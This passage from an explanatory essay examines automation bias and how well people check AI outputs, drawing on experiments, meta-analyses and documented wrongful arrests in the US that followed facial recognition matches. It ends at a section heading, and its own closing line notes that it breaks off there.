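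*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some used AI to explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with working without AI, *c* was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift.

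Participants without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower criterion was not clearly worse in this experiment. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they tested lay people on word puzzles, and knowing more about word puzzles is a weak stand-in for professional expertise.

The same formulas can describe how well an operator spots the AI's mistakes. The operator who overruled 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones has a *d′* of about 1.1, which shows some skill. If the theory's usual bell curves apply, this operator could cut their total from 100 errors to about 76 at best by demanding more evidence before overruling the AI, only one fewer than with pure deference. To do much better, the operator would need better information or more skill at recognising wrong outputs.

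### Whether "bias" is the right word

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be sensible reliance. People have limited attention, and checking an output that is right 94% of the time is usually wasted effort. Anyone who follows such a system will accept some wrong outputs, and an investigator who starts from those cases will find deference in every one of them. The students who followed Skitka's aid outscored those without it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe the causes of errors and so lead employers to favour remedies, such as training, that don't address all of those causes.

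The best way to tell deference from justified reliance is to test whether operators accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. An operator who accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones is doing some checking, but one who accepts 95% of both is not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates reliance, which it defines as the probability of following the AI, from the ability to tell cases apart. It compares people's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task, so that losses from following the AI too much or too little can be measured separately from losses from failing to tell cases apart.

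An operator who can't tell an accurate system's correct identifications from its wrong ones may still be right to follow it. The operator isn't biased in doing so, but the human check then does nothing to stop errors. An institution that defends its use of AI by pointing to human review needs reviewers who can tell the difference, even if it is reasonable for those who can't to follow the system.

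### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most identification does, the second figure was −0.27.

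When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, though they did not test this directly.

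The hotel-review result is evidence against blanket deference. Accepting every output would have given participants the AI's 73% accuracy. They scored 69%, so they must have overruled about four more right outputs than wrong ones in every 100 cases. They may also have accepted many of the AI's wrong outputs, but on balance they overruled it too often. Some professionals also rely too little on AI, including radiologists who discount it and soldiers who are averse to it.

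The average loss is less certain than the gain over people alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect for studies from 2022 and 2023. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores also sets a slightly too high standard, because the better score is sometimes ahead by luck.

A newer analysis nevertheless found the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The agents did nearly all the work, with only small human audits, and results varied widely between experiments. The analysis also covers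 only generative AI, not simpler classifiers, so the 2024 figures are probably the closer guide to software that matches faces or marks scans. Neither average gives extra weight to the most harmful errors, so an operator who prevents a few wrongful arrests but misses many leads would lower both.

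## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists 15 known cases, as of June 2026, in which US police wrongly arrested someone because of a false face match. The earliest dates from February 2019. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024, so there are at least 16 known cases. In November 2026, a judge allowed his suit to proceed, ID Tech reported.

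The count leaves out innocent people whom the software matched correctly. In July 2024, police in Miami jailed Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 check. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), the software had correctly matched him to the man in the bank's video, but a bank investigator had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch on the day of the fraud.

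### Why nobody knows the true number

Wrongful arrests can take months or years to become public. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, gives the months of the arrest and the first public report for 12 of the other cases. The gap ranges from two months to almost five years, with a median between nine and ten months, so more arrests from 2025 and 2026 will probably come to light.

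Many people never find out that a facial recognition search led police to them. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states and found that police seldom disclose the searches. Only seven states explicitly require disclosure by law. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail in St. Louis for an assault on a train platform, and his public defender learned of the search from a mention in the police report. If the officer had left it out, Gatlin's case might have looked like an ordinary mistake by a witness and been left out of counts of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. Those counts would also leave out innocent people who plead guilty.

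For its 2025 review, The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which the technology had led to arrests, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own written policies.

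The Post's figure counts departments, so it doesn't show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence. Not everyone arrested without such evidence was innocent. The 23 departments are also a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample. Clearview AI, just one vendor, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools.

The error rate is even harder to establish than the number of cases, because there is no national record of how many arrests police have made after a face match. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,600 such arrests but only 0.01% of 160,000. The error rate per search is different again, because a wrong match doesn't lead to an arrest if a detective drops it. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested the technology's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer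 choosing from a list.

Most of the people wrongly arrested are Black, including seven of the eight in the Post's review. One possible reason is that some algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces, as federal tests found in 2019. The make-up of mugshot galleries and how police choose which cases to run searches in could also be reasons, but 16 cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

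### Two arrests in Detroit

Facial recognition software returned hundreds of photos as possible matches for a thief filmed stealing watches from a shop, and Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked out Robert Williams. In a 2023 deposition, she explained her choice feature by feature: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". After Coulson's selection, Detroit police obtained a witness's identification of Williams from a photo lineup and arrested him in January 2020. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

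Coulson seems to have studied the face closely and still got it wrong. So the first assumption to fail was that an operator can tell a right match from a wrong one. The Michigan State Police told the Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. Detroit's investigators had a trained examiner's finding, so each agency could regard the other as the safeguard. The city later paid Williams $300,000 and tightened its rules.

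In February 2023, more than two years after Williams's arrest made national news, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match and another photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant. Yu and Wessler list the pregnancy among the visible differences between the people arrested and the suspects in the pictures, and noticing it takes no skill at comparing faces. Police treated the witness's choice in the lineup as confirmation of the match, but it was not independent evidence, because the software had supplied the face that the witness picked.

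Detroit police made three of the 15 arrests on the ACLU's list. That may reflect how the department used the software, or the attention Detroit received from lawyers and reporters after the Williams case.

### Warrants from another state

In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a state he had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, the police who sought the warrant appear not to have investigated whether he could have been in Louisiana at the time of the crime. If so, they formed no judgement of their own on the point that could most easily have cleared him. The Georgia officers could hear Reid's denials, but officers carrying out another state's warrant have little authority to reopen the case.

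Angela Lipps was arrested in Tennessee in the same way, but with one more police department involved. Fargo's detectives were wrong about which pictures West Fargo's police had used in their search, and they assumed that the fake ID in that search was the one used in a May 9 fraud in Fargo, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. In her suit, Lipps alleges that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the surveillance video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

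The detectives did not know what the software's output was based on, so their check failed at the first step. If the fake ID carried a photo of Lipps, the software matched it correctly.

Fargo police did not interview Lipps until December 19, 158 days after her arrest. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), the department did not learn that she was in local custody until December 5. But Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, reports on an email showing that six Fargo detectives were notified of the arrest in July. Fargo was not responsible for all of her time in jail, because Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter. After her transfer to North Dakota at the end of October, she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

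On December 12, her lawyer told the Fargo police about her alibi. The charges were dismissed by Christmas "without prejudice", which means prosecutors could charge her again if new evidence appeared.

In mid-March 2026 Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, defended the investigation as having "a number of checks and balances". A week later he acknowledged mistakes and said of West Fargo's result, "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect". A temporary order now requires a commander to approve each search and allows only state or federal agencies to run it. Lipps is seeking $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

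### A driver's licence against a casino's match

In September 2023 a facial recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger, a truck driver, as a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. Security staff stopped Killinger and called the police. He had several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driver's licence with his photo, but the officer, Richard Jager, arrested him for trespassing.

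According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager phoned a sergeant about the conflict between the match and the documents, and the sergeant told Jager to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the man's identity. The article also says Jager suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. On that theory, a genuine licence was no evidence of innocence, and stronger documents would not have helped Killinger, because they would have suggested an accomplice with better connections.

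According to Killinger's complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, that arrests based on facial recognition required corroboration, and that there had been none. Jager also testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses and had made arrests based on them, possibly hundreds of times. This Is Reno (2026) reports that Jager acknowledged receiving no training in facial recognition.

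Jager did not understand what a match could establish, and interpreted the contrary evidence to fit it. Refusing to proceed would also have meant going against local custom and a sergeant's instruction. But Jager noticed that the evidence conflicted with the match and asked for help, so a better-informed sergeant could have prevented the arrest.

The episode might not have become public without the lawsuit. A Reno detective who concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger later testified to being ordered not to write a report, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. The casino has settled with Killinger, and a judge has let him add the city as a defendant. According to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), the case was still active in October 2026, and the city's liability depends on how it trained its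 officers.

### The "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon's lawsuit gives the most detailed account of how a search result led to an arrest. No court has yet tested his account.

On November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images of the suspect to nearby police agencies. James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a search and replied on December 15 that the photos had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did not say that the result was only a lead or how many other candidates the search had returned.

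O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls that O'Connell was looking at his mugshot and the footage during the call and said, "I'm convinced it's you." In January another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who chose Dillon's. Nobody showed the girl any photos. The file then has no entries for more than six months, until O'Connell asked for a warrant on July 31, 2024.

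By then, according to the complaint, O'Connell had a good deal of information that the judge never received:

| What O'Connell allegedly had | What O'Connell allegedly told the judge |
|---|---|
| Blurry photographs of a screen | That the photos gave a "93% match" |
| The manager's statement that the suspect was a regular customer | Nothing about this, or about Dillon living more than 300 miles away |
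| A search of licence plate readers that found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | Nothing |
| Dillon's denial, and his description of a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing |
| An identification by a manager who had been busy working during the incident | That the manager picked Dillon and had described the suspect much as the victim had |

The distance is stronger evidence than the plate-reader data, because the readers could have missed a car, or Dillon could have come in someone else's. A man is very unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant five hours from his home, and O'Connell would have needed only a map to check the distance. The scar could also have been compared with the footage, but the images were so poor that the comparison might have been inconclusive.

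Police arrested Dillon at home on August 26. His wife told the deputy that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and the deputy answered, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24.

If the complaint is accurate, Walters passed on a number without the information needed to interpret it, and O'Connell did not ask for that information. O'Connell's own comparison came after the match, so it was not independent of it. Lack of time is a poor explanation, because seven and a half months passed between the match and the warrant request. The judge had the authority to refuse the warrant but lacked the evidence to justify refusing.

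### How a lead hardens into an identification

Gatlin's case, like Dillon's, began with a poor probe image. The attacker in the St. Louis video wore a hood and a surgical mask, and the software's manual called for a high-quality image. Matthew Shute, the transit police detective who ran the search, still built a case around one of the several people it returned.

Descriptions of the result then tend to become more certain as they pass from one person to the next. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was jailed for six months over bank frauds in Maryland. An unknown member of an email list for police and private investigators had run the search and sent her name to a bank investigator, who told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation.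 A reader could easily have taken that message for a second source. Elsewhere, the Post found a police report in which an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

Officers often leave easily available evidence unchecked. Fortune (2025), summarizing the Post's review, reports that in most cases police failed to gather basic information such as alibis. Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged with her location in Oklahoma, and Lipps had bank records. Checking such evidence requires a phone call or a records request, and the results do not depend on how much two faces look alike.

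Police don't always tell judges that they used facial recognition. According to Yu and Wessler, police in Maryland concealed the search from the court when they sought warrants for Kimberlee Williams. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". O'Connell did tell the judge about the search, and Fargo's charging documents mentioned one, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Disclosing the search is of limited value if the judge doesn't also learn how bad the picture was or what evidence contradicts the match.

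### Bad software or bad investigation

Police officials mostly blame the investigators. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of a detective who offered a face match as grounds for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's statewide search system, said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause from the search result alone. The trade publication Biometric Update also argued, in response to the Post's findings, that the problem was lax police work, not the biometrics.

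In Vernau's case the software's match was correct, and police still arrested an innocent man. Ordinary checks would probably have cleared most of the eight people in the Post's review before they were arrested. Better software would have made some of the false matches less likely, but it would not have led anyone to ask where Reid was on the day of the crime.

But police also cite human review as the reason a fallible search is safe to use. If careless investigation is common enough to explain these arrests, it undermines that assurance. Written rules were not enough either. Jacksonville Beach's policy told officers to make their own "identity determination" and not to act solely on the search result, but it did not specify what evidence would count. O'Connell could have believed a photo lineup met the requirement.

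Facial recognition searches also make careless police work more dangerous. When a search returns the wrong person, that person looks like the suspect, so a glance at their photo seems to confirm the match. The same glance would usually expose a wrong name from an anonymous caller, because most people named that way look nothing like the suspect.

Facial recognition also helps to solve crimes. Police credit it with leads in many difficult cases, including the investigation of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which has produced more than 1,200 convictions. Federal investigators in that case also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and it is unclear how many of those people they would have found without the software. Still, the investigation is a reasonable example of the use that defenders of facial recognition have in mind, in which the search supplies a name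 and investigators build the case with other evidence.

The Florence police, who arrested Osorio, made four arrests after face matches without independent corroboration, according to the Post. One of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were pending in January 2025. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended leaving such identifications to officers' judgement: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods."

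### What the cases can show about deference

These cases cannot show how often police accept wrong matches, because a case becomes known only after someone has accepted one. If detectives rejected 99 of every 100 wrong matches, the remaining arrests would look just like these. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps is a rare public example of police declining to act on a wrong match, and it became known only because Fargo did charge Lipps.

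They also don't show that the officers would have treated a human source differently. More than a quarter of US exonerations since 1989, 986 in all, have involved a mistaken witness identification, and most of those convictions had nothing to do with AI. Officers under pressure to close a case may pursue any name they are given. In Gatlin's case, the judge described a detective as "over zealous" to solve the crime. Asked in court whether the steps that led to Gatlin were a reliable way to identify a suspect, Shute answered, "I do not." That sounds more like willingness to use whatever the software produced than faith in it. If O'Connell deliberately kept evidence from the judge, as Dillon alleges, O'Connell must have understood that it weakened the case.

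Killinger's arrest comes closest to clear deference, because Jager had contrary evidence in the licence and has since testified that the match lacked corroboration. But the sergeant's instruction and the department's custom may have mattered as much as trust in the software. Dillon's case would also qualify if his allegations are true. Robert Williams's case is a poor example of deference, because Coulson examined the face and made a mistake that another examiner might have made without any software.

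In other cases, the police had not checked for contrary evidence before making an arrest. Officers in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else, according to Yu and Wessler. This is closer to complacency than to overriding the evidence, and it leaves open what the officers would have done with the results. There is a partial answer in the Fargo case, where the detective agreed to drop the charges against Lipps 11 days after her lawyer told police about the alibi.

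## How well people check a face match the computer has made

Experiments can measure how often people catch a wrong match, because the researchers know which photographs show the same person. The known wrongful arrests don't show this rate. The experiments test two of the four premises: that the operator can tell right matches from wrong ones, and that the operator judges independently of the software.

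### Comparing the faces of strangers

People easily recognise faces they know but are much worse at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) puts the average person's error rate on such comparisons at 20% to 30%.

Checking a list of candidates is even harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from software that Australian passport officers used to catch applicants who already held a passport under another name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant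 or say that none of the faces matched.

Untrained participants, mostly students, were right 47.6% of the time. Passport officers, who checked about 60 lists a day on average as part of their job, were right 48.1% of the time, and those with more years in the job did no better. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but never caught a fraudster. Seven specialist examiners, who make detailed facial comparisons in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as the others did but were less likely to pick the wrong person.

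The software makes the task harder. In a 1999 experiment with ten-face line-ups that researchers assembled by hand, people made errors about 30% of the time. The photographs in that experiment were taken minutes apart, and the adult passport photographs almost ten years apart on average, but ageing cannot explain why people picked someone from lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that the software, searching a million faces, found more convincing wrong ones than a person could find in a small collection. Algorithms have improved since 2015 and galleries have grown, so the wrong faces on today's lists are probably at least as convincing.

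It is unclear how much practice helps. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which professional reviewers who did at most ten comparisons a day made errors 24% of the time, compared with 19% for novices. Professionals who did more than 50 a day made errors 10% of the time. But employers may give more of this work to people who are already good at it, and the Australian officers, who reviewed 60 lists a day, did no better than untrained participants.

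Some people are much better at it. Towler and colleagues gave the passport test to seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, who scored 76%. The researchers also compared several groups on an international proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs. They scored each group by how often it would rate a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%:

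| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices (65 London police officers and 41 students) | 76.2% |
| Ten face recognition algorithms | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners working alone | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratory teams | 97.4% |

Many of the super-recognisers' errors were "same person" answers given with high confidence. The examiners made no errors of that kind and called almost 10% of the pairs inconclusive. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs. In an earlier experiment, examiners who had only two seconds per pair did no better than students.

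The second premise is therefore reasonable for a specialist with time and good pictures, though even such a specialist makes some errors. It is much weaker for an ordinary police officer.

### What a "same person" label does

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested whether people judge face matches independently. Each of 376 volunteers looked at 12 pairs of faces and rated how certain they were that the two photographs showed the same person. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer for one group and from a human for another. The volunteers didn't know that the labels were right only half the time.

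| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed *c*, the amount of resemblance people required before accepting a pair. The differences in *d′* were within the margin of error, so there was no clear sign that the labels made people worse at telling faces apart. This counts against an earlier suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have lowered *d′*.

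The labels had a fairly small effect. Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of different-person pairs with a "same person" label and 19% of those with no label. About three-quarters of the mistakes would therefore probably have happened anyway, so limited skill at comparing faces did more harm in this experiment than the labels did.

Labels influence people more when the pictures are worse. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a surgical-style mask digitally added to one face in each pair. Without masks, people accepted 16% of different-person pairs labelled "different people" and 21% of those labelled "same person". With masks, these figures were 13% and 33%. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people were just as confident. Telling them that the algorithm could be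 wrong reduced the labels' extra influence. A match is therefore most likely to sway an officer when the picture is like the one of the masked attacker in the Gatlin case.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people generally did worse at matching faces when the computer gave them a wrong label than when it gave them a label showing only that it had reached no decision.

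### Whether this is "automation" bias

Howard and colleagues found that the supposed source of the labels made almost no difference. Changing a label from "different people" to "same person" raised wrongful acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when the source was a computer and by 8.3 points when it was a human, even though 18% of the volunteers in the human-source group said they didn't trust a human to identify someone and only 8% of those in the computer-source group said this of a computer.

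A verdict from another person can also influence people who are good with faces. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) had 195 people watch short videos of someone walking down a corridor and then judge whether a photograph showed the same person. Before some judgements, participants read a verdict that supposedly came from a super-recogniser. When the photograph showed the person in the video, reading that it was a match made participants more accurate, faster and more confident. Participants with better face recognition skills were no less susceptible to the verdicts, though only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser.

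People gave the computer's labels more weight than they deserved, so "automation bias" is still a fair name for what happened. But these experiments suggest that a prior verdict from any source can have the same effect, so automation itself may not have been the cause. If so, making officers more sceptical of computers would not be enough. A detective who hears that a colleague has confirmed a match may be swayed just as much, and so may a second examiner who knows which face the first one chose.

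But Howard's volunteers knew nothing about how accurate either source was. An officer who has heard that an algorithm finds the right person 99.9% of the time might well give it more weight than a colleague's opinion.

### Scores and places on the list

Candidate lists often come with scores and a ranking instead of a simple "same person" label. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 lay people a real surveillance image of an armed robber and three faces that software had supposedly found. All three were similar-looking people who were presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the faces "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

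Participants rated the face with a score of 98 as most like the robber (4.21 on a seven-point scale), followed by the face with a score of 90 (3.58) and the one with a score of 84 (3.20). The scores changed how alike the faces seemed but didn't noticeably change whom people picked. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, 34.5% chose the face scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84, which is about what chance would produce. The paper's summary that automation bias "impeded" identification is therefore too strong a description of the choices. A study with 110 such participants could miss an effect of several percentage points, but probably not a very large one.

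More worryingly, almost three-quarters of the participants picked an innocent person. The experiment can't show whether the scores contributed to this, because everyone saw scores and all three were high. A list of faces scoring between 84 and 98 may lead people to think the culprit must be among them.

In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with randomly assigned personal details, and these did change people's choices. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before and 22.6% the one who had supposedly served in the military. Another 26.2% chose the man who was supposedly in prison when the crime took place, possibly because some noticed only that he had been in prison. The first task used white faces and the second black ones, so the difference in results may not be due only to the switch from scores to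 personal details. Still, the result matters for police who search booking photos, because everyone in those photos has an arrest record.

An experiment based on the Italian police's face search system also found no clear effect of similarity scores on people's choices. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces, with or without similarity percentages. When the person they were looking for was absent, participants wrongly picked someone from 28% to 41% of the lists, depending on the layout. The percentages made no significant difference overall, but when participants saw one face at a time, wrong picks rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% when participants were told to ignore the percentages. With only 20 people in each group, this pattern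 could be due to chance.

A candidate's place on the list can affect experts' decisions, at least with fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues, who ran fingerprints through a search system and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one. Face searches also rank their candidates, so face examiners may treat the top one differently even when the scores are hidden, though comparing faces is a different task.

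### People with software, and software alone

Labels from accurate software help people on average. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, this time with some participants seeing the software's answers on the screen. The researchers based these answers on a real algorithm but added mistakes so that the software was right on 97.6% of pairs, and they told participants how accurate it was. In the first of five experiments, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5% among people who saw the software's answers, while a control group without them stayed at about 75%.

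The people checking the matches would have done much better by accepting every answer the software gave. On average they made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the software made two. At most two of their errors could have come from accepting a wrong answer, so at least 12 came from overruling right ones.

Participants were also poor at catching the software's mistakes. When the software wrongly labelled two different people "same", participants were about 15 percentage points less accurate than others who had judged the same pairs without help, though there were too few of these pairs for a precise estimate. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the software make mistakes only on easy pairs, which more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct these mistakes.

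Participants aided by the software did worse than it did alone in all the experiments where it was highly accurate. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that everyone who used an error-free system still made mistakes, whether they saw its similarity scores or only its decisions.

The participants in these experiments overruled the software too often, yet still accepted many of its mistakes. Telling them to trust it less might have prevented a few wrong matches but would probably have made them reject even more correct ones. These results aren't a reason for police to drop the human check, because the software in the experiments was nearly always right, whereas a search with a grainy image may well return the wrong person.

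### What an officer's "same" is worth

In the earlier example of grainy images, 1,000 searches produced 250 right hits and 600 wrong ones, so a hit was right about 29% of the time. Suppose an officer now compares each hit with the probe image and says "same" to 90% of the true pairs and 50% of the lookalikes:

- Right hits accepted: 0.9 × 250 = 225
- Wrong hits accepted: 0.5 × 600 = 300
- Share of accepted hits that are right: 225/525, or about 43%

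The check is worth doing, because the officer removed half of the wrong matches and rejected only 25 correct ones. But a match the officer accepts is still more likely to be wrong than right.

The check adds so little because its likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. This ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the identification is right than if it is wrong. Before the check, the odds that a hit is right are 250/600. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds after the check, (250/600) × 1.8 = 0.75, or three right hits for every four wrong ones.

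The 50% figure is an assumption, but not an outlandish one. Carragher and Hancock note that White's participants correctly rejected only 45% of the lists without the applicant, which means they wrongly picked someone from 55%. Comparing a single pair is easier than checking eight faces, but passport photographs are much clearer than a grainy still. The result depends heavily on this figure, as the table shows for an officer who still accepts 90% of the true pairs:

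| Lookalikes the officer accepts | Accepted hits that are right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 10% | 79% |

A specialist might achieve the figures in the last row with good pictures, but may have to call many grainy ones inconclusive. Adding a second officer with the same skills would raise the 43% to about 57% if the two made mistakes independently. The true figure would be lower, because a lookalike who fooled the first officer is more likely to fool the second.

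### How a match taints a photo lineup

The next step is often to show the suspect's photo to a witness. A lineup puts the suspect among fillers, people whom police know to be innocent. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* explains that if the witness picks a filler, police know the choice is wrong, and the filler is in no danger of arrest. Such mistakes are common. In field studies cited by Fitzgerald, covering 6,734 cases, witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time.

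Fillers, the people in a lineup who are not suspects, protect an innocent suspect by drawing some of the mistaken picks. They don't provide this protection when the suspect stands out from them, according to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who guessed would pick the suspect one time in six.

A face search can undermine this protection even if police follow the usual rules and choose fillers who fit the witness's description, such as "a heavy man in his forties with a beard". The software found the suspect by comparing his face with a picture of the culprit, which contains far more detail than any description. A man it wrongly picks may therefore look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do. A witness could then be drawn to the innocent suspect because she remembers the culprit fairly well.

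Fitzgerald contrasts face-matching errors, which a lineup tends to repeat, with fingerprint errors, which it can expose. US investigators wrongly matched Ouhnane Daoud's fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield. The mistake had nothing to do with Mayfield's face, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no particular reason to pick Mayfield out of a lineup.

This problem is older than face recognition software. Fitzgerald gives the example of Thomas Haynesworth. A crime victim wrongly identified him on the street, and four more victims then picked him out of police lineups. Several witnesses may agree because the same resemblance misled them all.

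A lineup can also be less accurate than the face recognition search it is meant to check. In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024) showed 237 people videos of real crimes and asked them to pick the perpetrators from six-photo lineups. In some lineups, an innocent lookalike replaced the perpetrator. An open-source face recognition system told the guilty from the innocent better than the participants did. The system could compare the photos directly with the video, while the participants had to rely on memory, as real witnesses do. The experiment used only six videos.

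Fitzgerald notes that a security guard who had not witnessed the crime picked Robert Williams from the photo lineup. The guard had no memory of the thief for the lineup to test.

Garvie points out that an officer looking through a candidate list is doing much the same thing as a witness looking at a lineup. But the list usually has no fillers, people the police already know are innocent, so whichever face the officer picks can become a suspect.

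### From volunteers to police officers

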